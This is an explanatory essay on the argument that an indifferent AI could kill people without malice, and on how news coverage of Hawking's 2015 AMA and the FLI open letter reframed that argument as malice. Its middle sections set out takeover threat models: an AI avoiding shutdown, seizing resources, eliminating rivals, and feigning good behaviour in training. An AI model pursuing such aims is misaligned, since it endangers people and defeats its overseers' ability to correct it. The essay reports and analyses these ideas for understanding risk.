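# Why popular explanations of AI risk turn indifference into malice

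## The argument that an AI could kill without ill will

The indifference argument holds that a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could gravely harm people without wishing them ill, because its goals give them no weight. A few writers developed the argument between about 2007 and 2014, and some AI researchers still give it as their main reason for fearing human extinction. Journalists, politicians and critics often give it a malice framing, restating it as a fear of machines that hate people, resent them or crave power. The original argument has more parts and qualifications than its slogans suggest.

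The argument's best-known line comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction from AI. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, adding that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else. The line belongs to a scenario in which an AI has gained molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Yudkowsky argued that such a system "need not bother with marching robot armies or blackmail". It could rearrange the matter of the solar system to fit whatever it optimizes for, which would kill everyone unless it took living things into account.

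Two years later, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) used the contrast as a section heading, "Indifference, Not Malice", in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They dismissed the robot rebellion, in which AIs develop "primate-like resentment for their low tribal status", as science fiction. They thought competition for the scarce resources humans need to survive was a more plausible danger. An AI that harvested all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy might serve its goals better by using that energy for something other than keeping people alive.

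### The five steps

Authors divide the argument into steps differently. The steps below draw mostly on *The Problem*, a long statement that MIRI posted in February 2025 and revised that December.

1. A very capable system acts to bring about particular outcomes.
2. Its makers cannot reliably set which outcomes it pursues.
3. What it pursues gives people no weight.
4. Most such pursuits call for resources and freedom from interference, which conflicts with people's interests.
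5. The system is capable enough to prevail.

Step 1 implies nothing about feelings. MIRI counts a system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has anything like human desires. The argument uses "goal", "pursue" and "want" only in this sense. Stockfish, the top chess program, fits the definition. If an opponent blocks one of its plans, it switches to another, and appeals to fairness or mercy have no effect. MIRI expects the same of more general systems because long tasks involve obstacles, and a system that reliably finishes such tasks must be able to get around them. To an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall.

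Step 2 gives the cause of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they have little ability to predict what it will do in new conditions. MIRI separates the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue ("outer alignment") from the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system ("inner alignment"), and considers inner alignment more fundamental. It draws an analogy with evolution, in which natural selection favoured only reproductive fitness, yet people ended up liking sugar and fat. Those foods went with good nutrition until people invented junk food.

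A wrong goal could be wrong in any direction, so step 3 needs its own support. Some of it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A system could plan brilliantly and aim only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom thought such a system would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and it does not show that the systems companies actually build will have goals that leave people out.

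In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. This happens because the smallest gain on a variable that counts outweighs any loss on one that does not. If the objective leaves out the oxygen in the air, people could die as a result. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

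Step 4 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that harmless goals do not guarantee a harmless system, because sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, applies this to a chess-playing robot. The robot cannot play chess once it is turned off, so any course of action that ends in shutdown scores very low by its own measure. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play more, and the measure does not count the harm it does to people in getting them.

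Bostrom later sorted the intermediate aims into preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything it valued. Bostrom adds in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

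The argument's vocabulary was troublesome from the beginning. Omohundro, one of its first proponents, was already comparing the robot to a dangerous human in 2008, when he told his audience that it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Bostrom thought even the word "drive" was misleading, because it suggests a psychological pull that willpower sometimes resists. He observed that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though doing so helps most people pursue their other goals.

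Step 5 makes the conflict of interests catastrophic, since a weak system that resists interference is only a nuisance. MIRI suggests picturing superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do nearly two hundred years of thinking in a week, though MIRI grants that experiments would slow them down.

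### Side-effect harm, instrumental harm and malice

The five steps leave open how people would die, and proponents describe several ways. Side-effect harm is harm that an agent causes while pursuing something else and that its plan does not require. One of MIRI's examples is an AI that builds machinery so fast that the waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months. The plan would work just as well if people survived the heat. Instrumental harm is harm that an agent does deliberately because it helps reach another goal, without valuing the harm itself. People who have built one superintelligence might build a second with different goals, and MIRI expects an AI that could easily eliminate all its rivals to do so. In that case, the plan would fail if people survived. A malicious agent has its victims' suffering or death as one of its goals, and would go on hurting them even when that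 brought it nothing else.

The line about atoms describes a borderline case between side-effect and instrumental harm. The AI's plan doesn't require anyone to die, but it does require the matter in a human body, and taking that matter inevitably kills the person.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher and frequent co-author of Yudkowsky's, describes both kinds of harm for readers who suspect that an indifferent AI would leave them alone. An AI that enclosed the sun to collect its energy would freeze the biosphere without attacking anyone. It would also have reason to remove humans, the only species known to produce superintelligences. *Forget woke chatbots* reports that Yudkowsky made both points on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, saying that something very powerful and indifferent to you tends to wipe you out "on purpose or as a side effect".

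When people explain the argument, they can easily lose the point that the AI would kill on purpose. If a system kills people because they might switch it off, their deaths are a step in its plan, so a journalist who writes "the AI decides to kill us" has described the plan correctly. The journalist goes wrong if the next clause attributes that decision to hatred. A hired killer may have nothing against the victim, but no court would call the death an accident. A writer who calls the deaths an accident to avoid portraying an evil machine therefore leaves out half of what MIRI and Soares describe, which is that the killing is deliberate.

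Power is the difficult case, because a system that seeks it as a means may behave for a long time like one that craves it. MIRI remarks that what looks like "power-seeking" in one context would pass for "good hustle" in another. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) called both the benevolent AI and the "psychopathic" AI of film and popular media anthropocentric stereotypes. Shanahan described the psychopathic AI as ruthlessly self-centred, regarding humans as inferiors and as competitors for resources. Step 4 also makes people and machines competitors for resources, but the indifference argument does not require the machine to feel contempt for people.

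The argument also does not prove that malice is impossible. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, with an exception. An agent in a conflict may gain by adding a goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and letting its opponents see the change. This deters them because they can see that the agent would carry out the threat. Such an agent could start out indifferent and become vindictive, though Omohundro treats the case as marginal.

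### A worked example

A small calculation, purely an illustration, separates indifference from malice. Suppose a system rates every plan by the rule

Score = output + w × change in human welfare

and carries out the plan with the highest score. The number w is the weight it gives to people. It has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Output | Change in human welfare | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = −1 |
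|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 103 | −50 | 53 | 103 | 153 |
| C | 90 | −80 | 10 | 90 | 170 |

With w = 1 the system picks A, which harms nobody. With w = 0 it picks B, and people lose 50 units of welfare for the sake of 3 more units of output. With w = −1 it picks C, and only in this malicious case does it give up output to do harm. C yields 13 units less output than B, but the system counts the additional suffering as a gain. An indifferent system would never choose C, since both A and B yield more output, which is all it counts.

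Plan B remains the best plan for any w between about −0.43 and 0.06. A system with slight goodwill (w = 0.05) picks it, and so does one with mild ill will (w = −0.2), so someone who saw only the damage from plan B could not tell which system had caused it. The figure of −50 also doesn't show whether the welfare loss is a side effect, such as poisoned rivers, or a means to the system's goal, such as removing people who would have interfered.

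Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a similar result in a more general setting. Their model divides a universe into regions and gives an agent a utility function that adds up the value of each region's state. The agent is indifferent to a region if that value stays the same whatever happens there. If the agent can get more resources out of such a region than it spends getting them, and the surplus lets it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy interferes with the region. A further theorem shows that an agent that cares a little about the region still interferes if its gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region, measured by its own utility function, as is the case for the system with w = 0.05.

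Benson-Tilsen and Soares also built a toy universe in which each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy or spend a unit to flip another bit, and it scores points for bits set to one, weighted by region. In a region with weight zero, it burns all the bits, or all but one, if there are enough zeros elsewhere for it to flip. Raising the weight above zero does not make the region safe, because the agent then sets as many of its bits as it can to one and burns most of the rest, whatever the inhabitants would have preferred. Benson-Tilsen and Soares stress that the model is simple. It assumes an agent that is more or less omniscient and stands apart from its environment, and they do not conclude that powerful AI is necessarily dangerous.

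### Where critics disagree

Steps 2 to 5 all have critics. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) questioned the theory behind steps 3 and 4 on four grounds. One was moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. If such facts exist and understanding them moves an agent to act on them, a very intelligent system might come to care about people by learning enough. Bostrom had anticipated this objection, arguing that an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully.

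People who accept much of the rest of the argument disagree about step 5. In a March 2016 blog post, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and accepted instrumental convergence, but saw no reason to think a very rapid gain in capability was plausible. A reader of *The problem* on the forum LessWrong similarly complained that MIRI's overall case relies on very fast progress. The reader thought that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make it far more complicated to judge whether an AI takeover is likely.

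The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes step 2 in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), arguing that makers need not set an AI's goals very precisely. He grants that training may leave an AI with a tangle of alien motives, which would be disastrous in a system that optimized the long-term future as hard as it could. But he argues that the aim is an AI that follows instructions safely, and that this depends mostly on the motives that make it reject options for going rogue. Those motives apply to actions rather than distant outcomes, and they have to work only on the dangerous inputs the system actually meets. Image classifiers, for example, are reliable enough for real use even though they make mistakes no human would make.

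MIRI answers that good conduct in training reveals little, because a setting in which an AI has no real chance of taking over differs fundamentally from one in which it does, and "lay low and act nice" is an obvious strategy for any system capable enough to think of it. Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in unfamiliar conditions, that an AI may find a harmful plan its scruples don't cover, and that relying on such systems to turn down power over humans "seems extremely dangerous". Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how well trained behaviour carries over to new situations, and Carlsmith is somewhat more reassured than MIRI by the record of existing systems, which MIRI finds almost no comfort in.

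A common objection to step 4 is that a powerful AI could get its resources elsewhere, since the universe holds vastly more energy and matter than the Earth does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the AI can take both, and that an indifferent agent will spare the Earth only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields. They think this is unlikely, because a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the plant and animal matter on it holds about ten times that much energy.

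In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether it killed them. In the worked example, if plan B's advantage shrinks from 3 units to a few billionths, the AI chooses plan A for almost any positive w. Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than to 99%. Christiano thought complete indifference was a less likely cause than war between AI systems, killings by weaker AIs during the takeover, or AI preferences at odds with human survival, which might include not liking humans very much.

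Soares answered that the post was only about what a completely indifferent AI would do. Soares thought that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, and that an AI that cared a little about something like humans might replace them with a version it liked better. This reply defends the inference from indifference to death, but much of the argument then depends on step 3, where both sides rely on intuitions about minds that nobody has yet built.

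### What the motive does to the remedy

A company could guard against malice by testing its systems for hostility and discarding any that showed it, but an indifferent system would pass. In the worked example, the test catches the system with w = −1 and passes the one with w = 0, so plan B goes ahead. Steps 2 to 4 still hold, because the makers still cannot reliably set what the system pursues, its goals still give people no weight, and resources and freedom from interference are still useful. MIRI makes a similar point about the inside of the machine, where it expects no dedicated "badness" circuits for developers to watch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw two other remedies from the argument: avoiding building powerful autonomous maximizers, and finding goals that give such systems the right incentives towards people. MIRI doubts that anyone can do the second in time and wants a worldwide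 halt.

Caplan's 2016 post shows how quickly the remedy can shift, even when a reader has the argument in front of him. Yudkowsky had asked which of four statements Caplan denied, and Caplan agreed with the one saying that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". Two points later he called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry and asked for a stronger premise, that AIs have a real chance of being "dangerously un-nice". He found that plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he thought the AIs would be no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. A commenter pointed out that the statement Caplan had accepted seemed to imply that dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident.

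## How wording changes between the expert and the headline

Caplan was answering Yudkowsky directly, but most people encounter the indifference argument in the news, after a press officer, a reporter, a headline writer and a picture editor have each worked on it. A statement by the physicist Stephen Hawking is a useful example because it is short, many outlets reported it within a day or two, and Hawking wrote it to correct the framing of AI risk as malice.

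### Hawking's answer about the ants

In July 2015 Reddit opened an "Ask Me Anything" session (AMA) with Hawking, who posted his replies on 8 October. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchanges about AI for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. One questioner, who taught AI and robotics, kept having "The Terminator Conversation" with students. The teacher thought the real danger was software with no motives and no "evil morality" that ruthlessly optimizes a function people wrote, and complained that the media often presented Hawking's views as a belief in "evil AI".

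Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent AI will be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and people are in trouble if those goals aren't aligned with theirs. He compared this to running a hydroelectric project. If there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, it's "too bad for the ants", even though the person in charge probably doesn't hate them.

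This answer contains steps 1, 3 and 5 of the indifference argument: an agent pursues a goal, its victims don't matter to it, and they cannot stop it. Step 2 appears only as an "if", since Hawking doesn't explain why an AI's goals would be wrong. Step 4 is missing. The harm to the ants is only a side effect.

Hawking supplied step 4 in two other answers. Citing Omohundro, he wrote that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources "as a step toward accomplishing whatever goal it has". This could cause problems for the people whose resources it takes. Readers need these answers as well as the ant analogy to follow the whole argument, but many outlets printed only the analogy.

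### What the outlets kept

The magazine WIRED and the telecoms company Nokia ran the session as part of a joint campaign. That morning they issued their own selection from it in PR Newswire's *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About The Future Of Technology, Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They cut the teacher's question to a line about "Terminator-style 'evil A.I.'", joining phrases that were some way apart in the original, and left out the description of software without motives. They kept all but the last sentence of the ant answer. They dropped both answers about survival and resources, so a reporter working only from the press release never saw step 4.

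At least two reporters probably worked from the press release. Several questions in CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) use its wording, and Griffin (2015), in the Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, quoted the shortened form of the teacher's question. Neither story includes the answers about survival and resources.

The two stories otherwise differ a lot. CNN chose a neutral headline, began with Hawking's taste in love songs and films, and reported that he thought his view had been misrepresented. But it added a villain by saying that someone had asked whether he believed in a "Skynet-like evil". Skynet is the AI that attacks humanity in the Terminator films, and the teacher had not mentioned it. CNN then quoted Hawking's answer about ants almost in full.

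The Independent's headline said that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever", above a photograph of an inventor in Beijing working on a home-made robot. Griffin's article opened by saying that machines could become so competent "that they kill us by accident", then quoted the same answer. The headline keeps step 5 and presents cleverness as the whole cause. "By accident" rules out malice and fits the ants, but it leaves out instrumental harm. The next day the newspaper ran Feltman (2015), *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA*, where the sentence about malice and competence appeared as a photo caption under a headline on another subject.

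Two digests led with Hawking's remarks on inequality. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* replaced the teacher's question with "Is Artificial Intelligence evil?" and removed Hawking's opening comment about the media, which turned his correction of the press into a reply to someone asking whether AI is evil. Quartz's *Stephen Hawking* used a more neutral question about why he was worried. Both outlets printed the ant answer and an answer about survival and resources, so their readers got more of the argument than CNN's or the Independent's did, although the headlines were unrelated to it.

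The strangest headline is Allen's *Professor Stephen Hawking is Scared of AI "Incompetence"*, on the technology site eTeknix. Allen quoted Hawking correctly on competence but then concluded that humanity must find "a middle-ground between under- and over-competence". This conclusion makes the danger depend on how capable an AI is and omits Hawking's condition about its goals. Allen also mistook a reader's question about unemployment for one that Hawking had asked Reddit users.

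Mental Floss' *10 Things We Learned From Stephen Hawking's AMA* has the most faithful heading of the group, which describes his view of AI as "risky, not evil". The quotation below it goes from competence to ants without the sentence about misaligned goals in between, so the reader learns that a machine might treat people like ants but not what would cause it to. Another heading refers to AI's possible "will to survive". The text underneath explains that survival would be a means to a programmed goal, but someone skimming the headings would conclude that the machine wants to live.

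Two outlets left out the ant answer. City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking* told its readers, who work largely in finance, to fear the super-rich owners of technology rather than robots. Hawking had said that automation's effect on living standards would depend on how people share the wealth, but he had not ranked that danger above the danger from robots. The A.V. Club's *Stephen Hawking did a Reddit AMA, and it was mostly about robots* summed up the questions as "whether AI would want to destroy us" and described a poor outlook for anyone who stands in the way of "free-thinking robots". Of these outlets, The A.V. Club came closest to presenting AI as malicious in its own voice, though "in the way" preserves part of step 4.

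| Outlet | Subject of the headline | Ant answer | Survival and resources | Steps a reader could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | The session itself | Yes | No | 1, 3, 5; 2 as an "if" |
| Griffin, Independent | AI wiping out humanity | Yes | No | 1, 3, 5; 2 as an "if" |
| World Economic Forum | Inequality | Yes | Yes | 1, 3, 4, 5; 2 as an "if" |
| Quartz | Jobs and inequality | Yes | Yes | 1, 3, 4, 5; 2 as an "if" |
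| Allen, eTeknix | Fear of "incompetence" | Yes | No | 1, 3, 5; 2 in the quotation, lost in the comment |
| Mental Floss | Ten facts about the session | In part | Yes | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| The A.V. Club | Robots | No | No | A trace of 4 |
| City A.M. | Rich owners of technology | No | No | None |

IBTimes UK's *Stephen Hawking Reddit AMA* also quoted the ant answer almost whole, though it oddly introduced the answer as being about "robotic life exceeding humans". UPI (2015) paraphrased it accurately in a single line. None of the outlets here told readers that Hawking feared an evil machine, but they usually left out step 4. These few stories cover an unusually easy case, since a reporter who quotes the words "isn't malice" can hardly present the speaker as afraid of malice.

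### The open letter of January 2015

Nine months earlier, the press had covered an open letter that contained no such denial. The Future of Life Institute released *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) on 11 January 2015 (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*), and the signatories included Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers. The letter is mostly about benefits, and describes an end to disease and poverty as "not unfathomable". It recommends research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". It touches on step 2 as a research problem, but does not describe an AI destroying anyone.

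Statt (2015) opened *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, an article on the technology site CNET, with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which he placed decades away. He then quoted the letter accurately. Omohundro had already compared an indifferent chess robot to a sociopath, so "sociopathic" alone doesn't distinguish the journalist's wording from the expert's. Statt's addition was "enslave", which implies that the machine wants to rule.

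The phrase about protecting mankind then moved from the headline into accounts of the letter's contents. In *AI Experts Sign Open Letter Pledging To Protect Mankind From Machines*, hypnosec, a user of the news forum Slashdot, wrote that the signatories wanted research to make AI more robust and beneficial "while protecting mankind from machines". The letter includes the call for research but nothing about protecting mankind from machines, which closely matches CNET's headline.

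Other outlets stayed closer to the letter's text. ITPro took the word "pitfalls" in its headline, *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, from the letter. In *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), the news agency AFP listed loss of control among the concerns, alongside autonomous weapons and the liability of self-driving cars. It described loss of control as AI systems ceasing to "align with human wishes", which is a brief and fair statement of misalignment.

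That same week, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused reporters at CNET and the BBC of covering the letter without interviewing anyone who had worked on it, and of using old quotations from Musk and Hawking instead. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told the magazine that it was meant partly to calm the public. He wanted research to ensure that systems given high-level goals don't achieve them by "something dramatically different than you could anticipate". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence.

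Popular Science had a good case against the headlines, but it ran two complaints together. Reporters had made the danger sound both more hostile and more central than the letter did. Selman's remark about unexpected ways of reaching a goal is close to step 2, but he also said that AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us". From this the magazine concluded that the whole fear was hype, and compared it to the scare about the Large Hadron Collider creating a black hole. In dismissing the killer androids, it had also dismissed the indifference argument. It soon had to add an update because Musk had given FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the writer admitted to having underplayed the organization's interest in superintelligence.

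### Terminator pictures

IFLScience illustrated its story on the same letter with a stock image and a caption about acting now "to prevent the creation of terminators". Campaigners have complained about such pictures for years. Better Images of AI (2023), a project that commissions alternative artwork, lists the Terminator as one of five features that dominate stock images of AI, along with humanoid robots, glowing brains, robot versions of Michelangelo's Adam and the color blue. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots* calls Terminator images "ubiquitous" and says an article that isn't about humanoid robots shouldn't have a picture of one. According to AIhub, pictures of military AI show white or metallic humanoids holding weapons or marching in ranks with angry expressions.

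An angry face does more than a metal body to suggest malice. The indifferent AI of the five steps could be software in a data centre, and a photograph of it would not show its attitude to people. Editors ordinarily use robots because they need something to show. Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots* grants that AI is hard to depict without photographing screens, and its writer admits to having used robot pictures too. A picture editor may choose a Terminator without having any view about the motives of machines, but readers still see a soldier built to kill.

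Counts of newspaper images give a milder picture than the campaigners do. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examines 818 images from 589 illustrated articles on AI in six German newspapers and magazines, published in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Human figures dominated the images, not robots. The sample consists of quality titles because the researchers found few illustrated AI articles in tabloids. They also describe a study by Kong, who found people in 72% of the AI images in the New York Times and 85% of those in China Daily. When those newspapers pictured an AI application, it was typically a humanoid robot.

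Zhai and colleagues got the opposite result with an automated analysis, in which robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues point out that this study doesn't name all its news outlets or explain how its software sorted the images. Terminator pictures are clearly common in stock-photo libraries, but the evidence that they dominate serious newspapers is weak. Hawking's AMA fits this pattern, since the World Economic Forum illustrated it with a picture of Hawking rather than a robot. A robot picture above a careful text can still do damage, because earlier research cited by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that the picture's message often overrides the text's when the two conflict.

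### Press releases and retelling

CNN and the Independent appear to have lost step 4 before their reporters started writing, although scientists tend to blame reporters for distortions. A large study found that health news also inherits distortions from its sources. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They coded each text for three things: how directly it advised readers to change their behaviour, how firmly it asserted a cause when the research had found only a correlation, and whether it applied animal or laboratory results to people. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal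 paper, for instance by stating that wine causes cancer when the paper had reported only that wine drinking and cancer occur together.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that did, after an exaggerated release | News stories that did, after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
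| Animal or laboratory results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, the news exaggerated it 81% of the time. Those are odds of about 4.3 to 1, roughly 20 times the odds of about 0.2 to 1 after an accurate release. Exaggerating did not clearly increase coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Caveats were rare, and Sumner and colleagues found no sign that including them discouraged coverage.

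The study is observational, so a third factor, such as a topic that people tend to overstate, could account for part of the link. It also measured the strength of claims, and none of its press releases dealt with a machine's motives. The parallel with Hawking is that reporters mostly pass on what the press office gives them. WIRED and Nokia didn't exaggerate anything he said, but an omission can be passed on in the same way as an exaggeration.

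People change the description of a risk further when they retell it. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier gave participants information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent and had them pass it along chains of ten people. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different from one chain to another. Participants passed on their impression of how risky the substance was more faithfully than the facts, because they reshaped the message to fit what they already believed. In the study's simulations, small initial biases tended to become more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

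If warnings about AI spread in the same way, a listener who already pictures the Terminator will pass on the alarm more reliably than the reason for it. This is a guess, because the experiment was about a chemical. A chemical has no motives to misreport, so the experiment could show that fear persists after its explanation is lost, but not that indifference gets retold as hatred.

### AnthroScore and human-like wording

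The best evidence on the wording of AI news comes from *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024), which estimates how strongly a sentence implies that a piece of technology is a person. The measure relies on the English use of "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things, and it works in four steps.

1. Software finds a sentence that mentions a technical object. Cheng and colleagues used eight words, including "algorithm", "system", "model" and "network".
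2. It replaces the mention with a blank. "The system must decide whether to admit it" becomes "____ must decide whether to admit it".
3. RoBERTa, a language model trained to guess missing words, gives a probability for each word that could fill the blank. The software adds up the probabilities of the human pronouns and, separately, those of the non-human ones.
4. The score is the natural logarithm of the first total divided by the second. Averaging over all the sentences gives the score for a text or a collection of texts.

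Written out, with P for probability, the formula is

A = log (P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that RoBERTa gives the human pronouns a total of 0.30 in the sentence above and the non-human ones 0.10. The ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. For "____ delivers forecast improvements", the totals might be 0.02 and 0.40, which gives a score of about −3. A score of zero means the two readings are equally likely. Most technical prose scores far below zero. A random sample of sentences averaged −3.28, which means "it" is about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she".

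To check the measure, two of the researchers read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked those that attributed human feelings, behaviour or thought to the technology. They agreed closely with each other, and the sentences they marked were significantly more likely to have above-average scores.

Cheng and colleagues then scored abstracts from about 602,000 computer science and statistics papers, posted between 2007 and 2023, for human-like wording. They did the same for 13,719 headlines, with their opening lines, from news articles that cited some of those papers. The headlines scored higher overall and within each of the ten largest research fields. Journalists might have picked papers whose abstracts already had human-like wording, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the abstracts of cited papers, and the headlines still scored higher. This is good evidence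 that human-like wording increases between the abstract and the headline, though we can't tell from it whether the reporter, the headline writer or a press officer added it.

Researchers have been moving in the same direction. Scores in the abstracts rose over the period, while scores in the headlines showed no statistically significant rise, perhaps in part because the news collection had only about 3,000 usable mentions. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) counted computer science abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero. The share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. When a reporter writes that a model "decides" or "understands", the word may therefore come from the paper itself.

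This human-like wording does not yet attribute malice to AI. The verbs that marked high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool", and a sentence can describe a machine as hiring people without making it cruel. One high-scoring sentence from a research abstract describes algorithms as the victims of attackers who have found ways to fool them. A news sentence saying that language models "don't actually think" also scores as human-like, even though it denies them a human ability, because the score depends on the surrounding words and not on what the sentence asserts. Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates nor loves you would probably score high for the same reason, and so would a headline about an AI that does hate you. To tell those two apart, someone has to read the articles and sort them by the motive they attribute to the machine.

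## What content analyses of AI news have measured

Nobody has yet measured how common the malice framing is. Researchers have counted the topics of AI news, its tone and the risks it mentions, but the main studies do not record whether a journalist attributes hatred, resentment or a lust for power to the AI. These studies are content analyses, which sort many texts into categories by fixed rules and count them. Many look for frames, the choices of content and wording that make one cause, problem or judgement stand out. Their figures still give a rough upper limit on how common the malice framing is, because a journalist can turn indifference into malice only in a story about an AI that harms people on its own initiative.

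### How often the news mentions extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, made the broadest count of the dangers reported in AI news. They collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify 16,312 articles that described at least one negative effect of AI, and to summarize and categorize each effect. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of these articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3% of all those collected.

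Even this small category covers more than the indifference argument. It includes human extinction, loss of control that leads to nuclear war, and AI that acts against human interests. Stories about vengeful machines and indifferent ones would both fit in it.

The 7.24% is also imprecise. GPT-4o's labels had an average F1 score of 0.60 across all categories when Allaham and colleagues compared them with human coding. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of labels that were right with the share of true cases found. The researchers reported only on the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases, and in some of those a third or more of its labels were wrong. Missed cases lower the total and false ones raise it, so the total may be more accurate than the individual labels.

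In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into the seven risk domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists. The evidence is hardly independent, since they used the same news database and the same months. GPT-4o did much better with these categories (F1 of 0.90), but they suit the question even less.

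One of them, "malicious actors & misuse", covers from 31.1% of the articles in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. The malicious actors are people who use AI for disinformation, cyberattacks or manipulation, though in right-leaning American outlets the category also included complaints that the government would "make AI woke". Another, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", covers 20% of the American articles, but it combines stories about AI that is too weak with stories about AI that is too powerful. Left-leaning outlets wrote about ChatGPT's crude guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI annihilating humankind. The share of articles about extinction is therefore much smaller than 20%.

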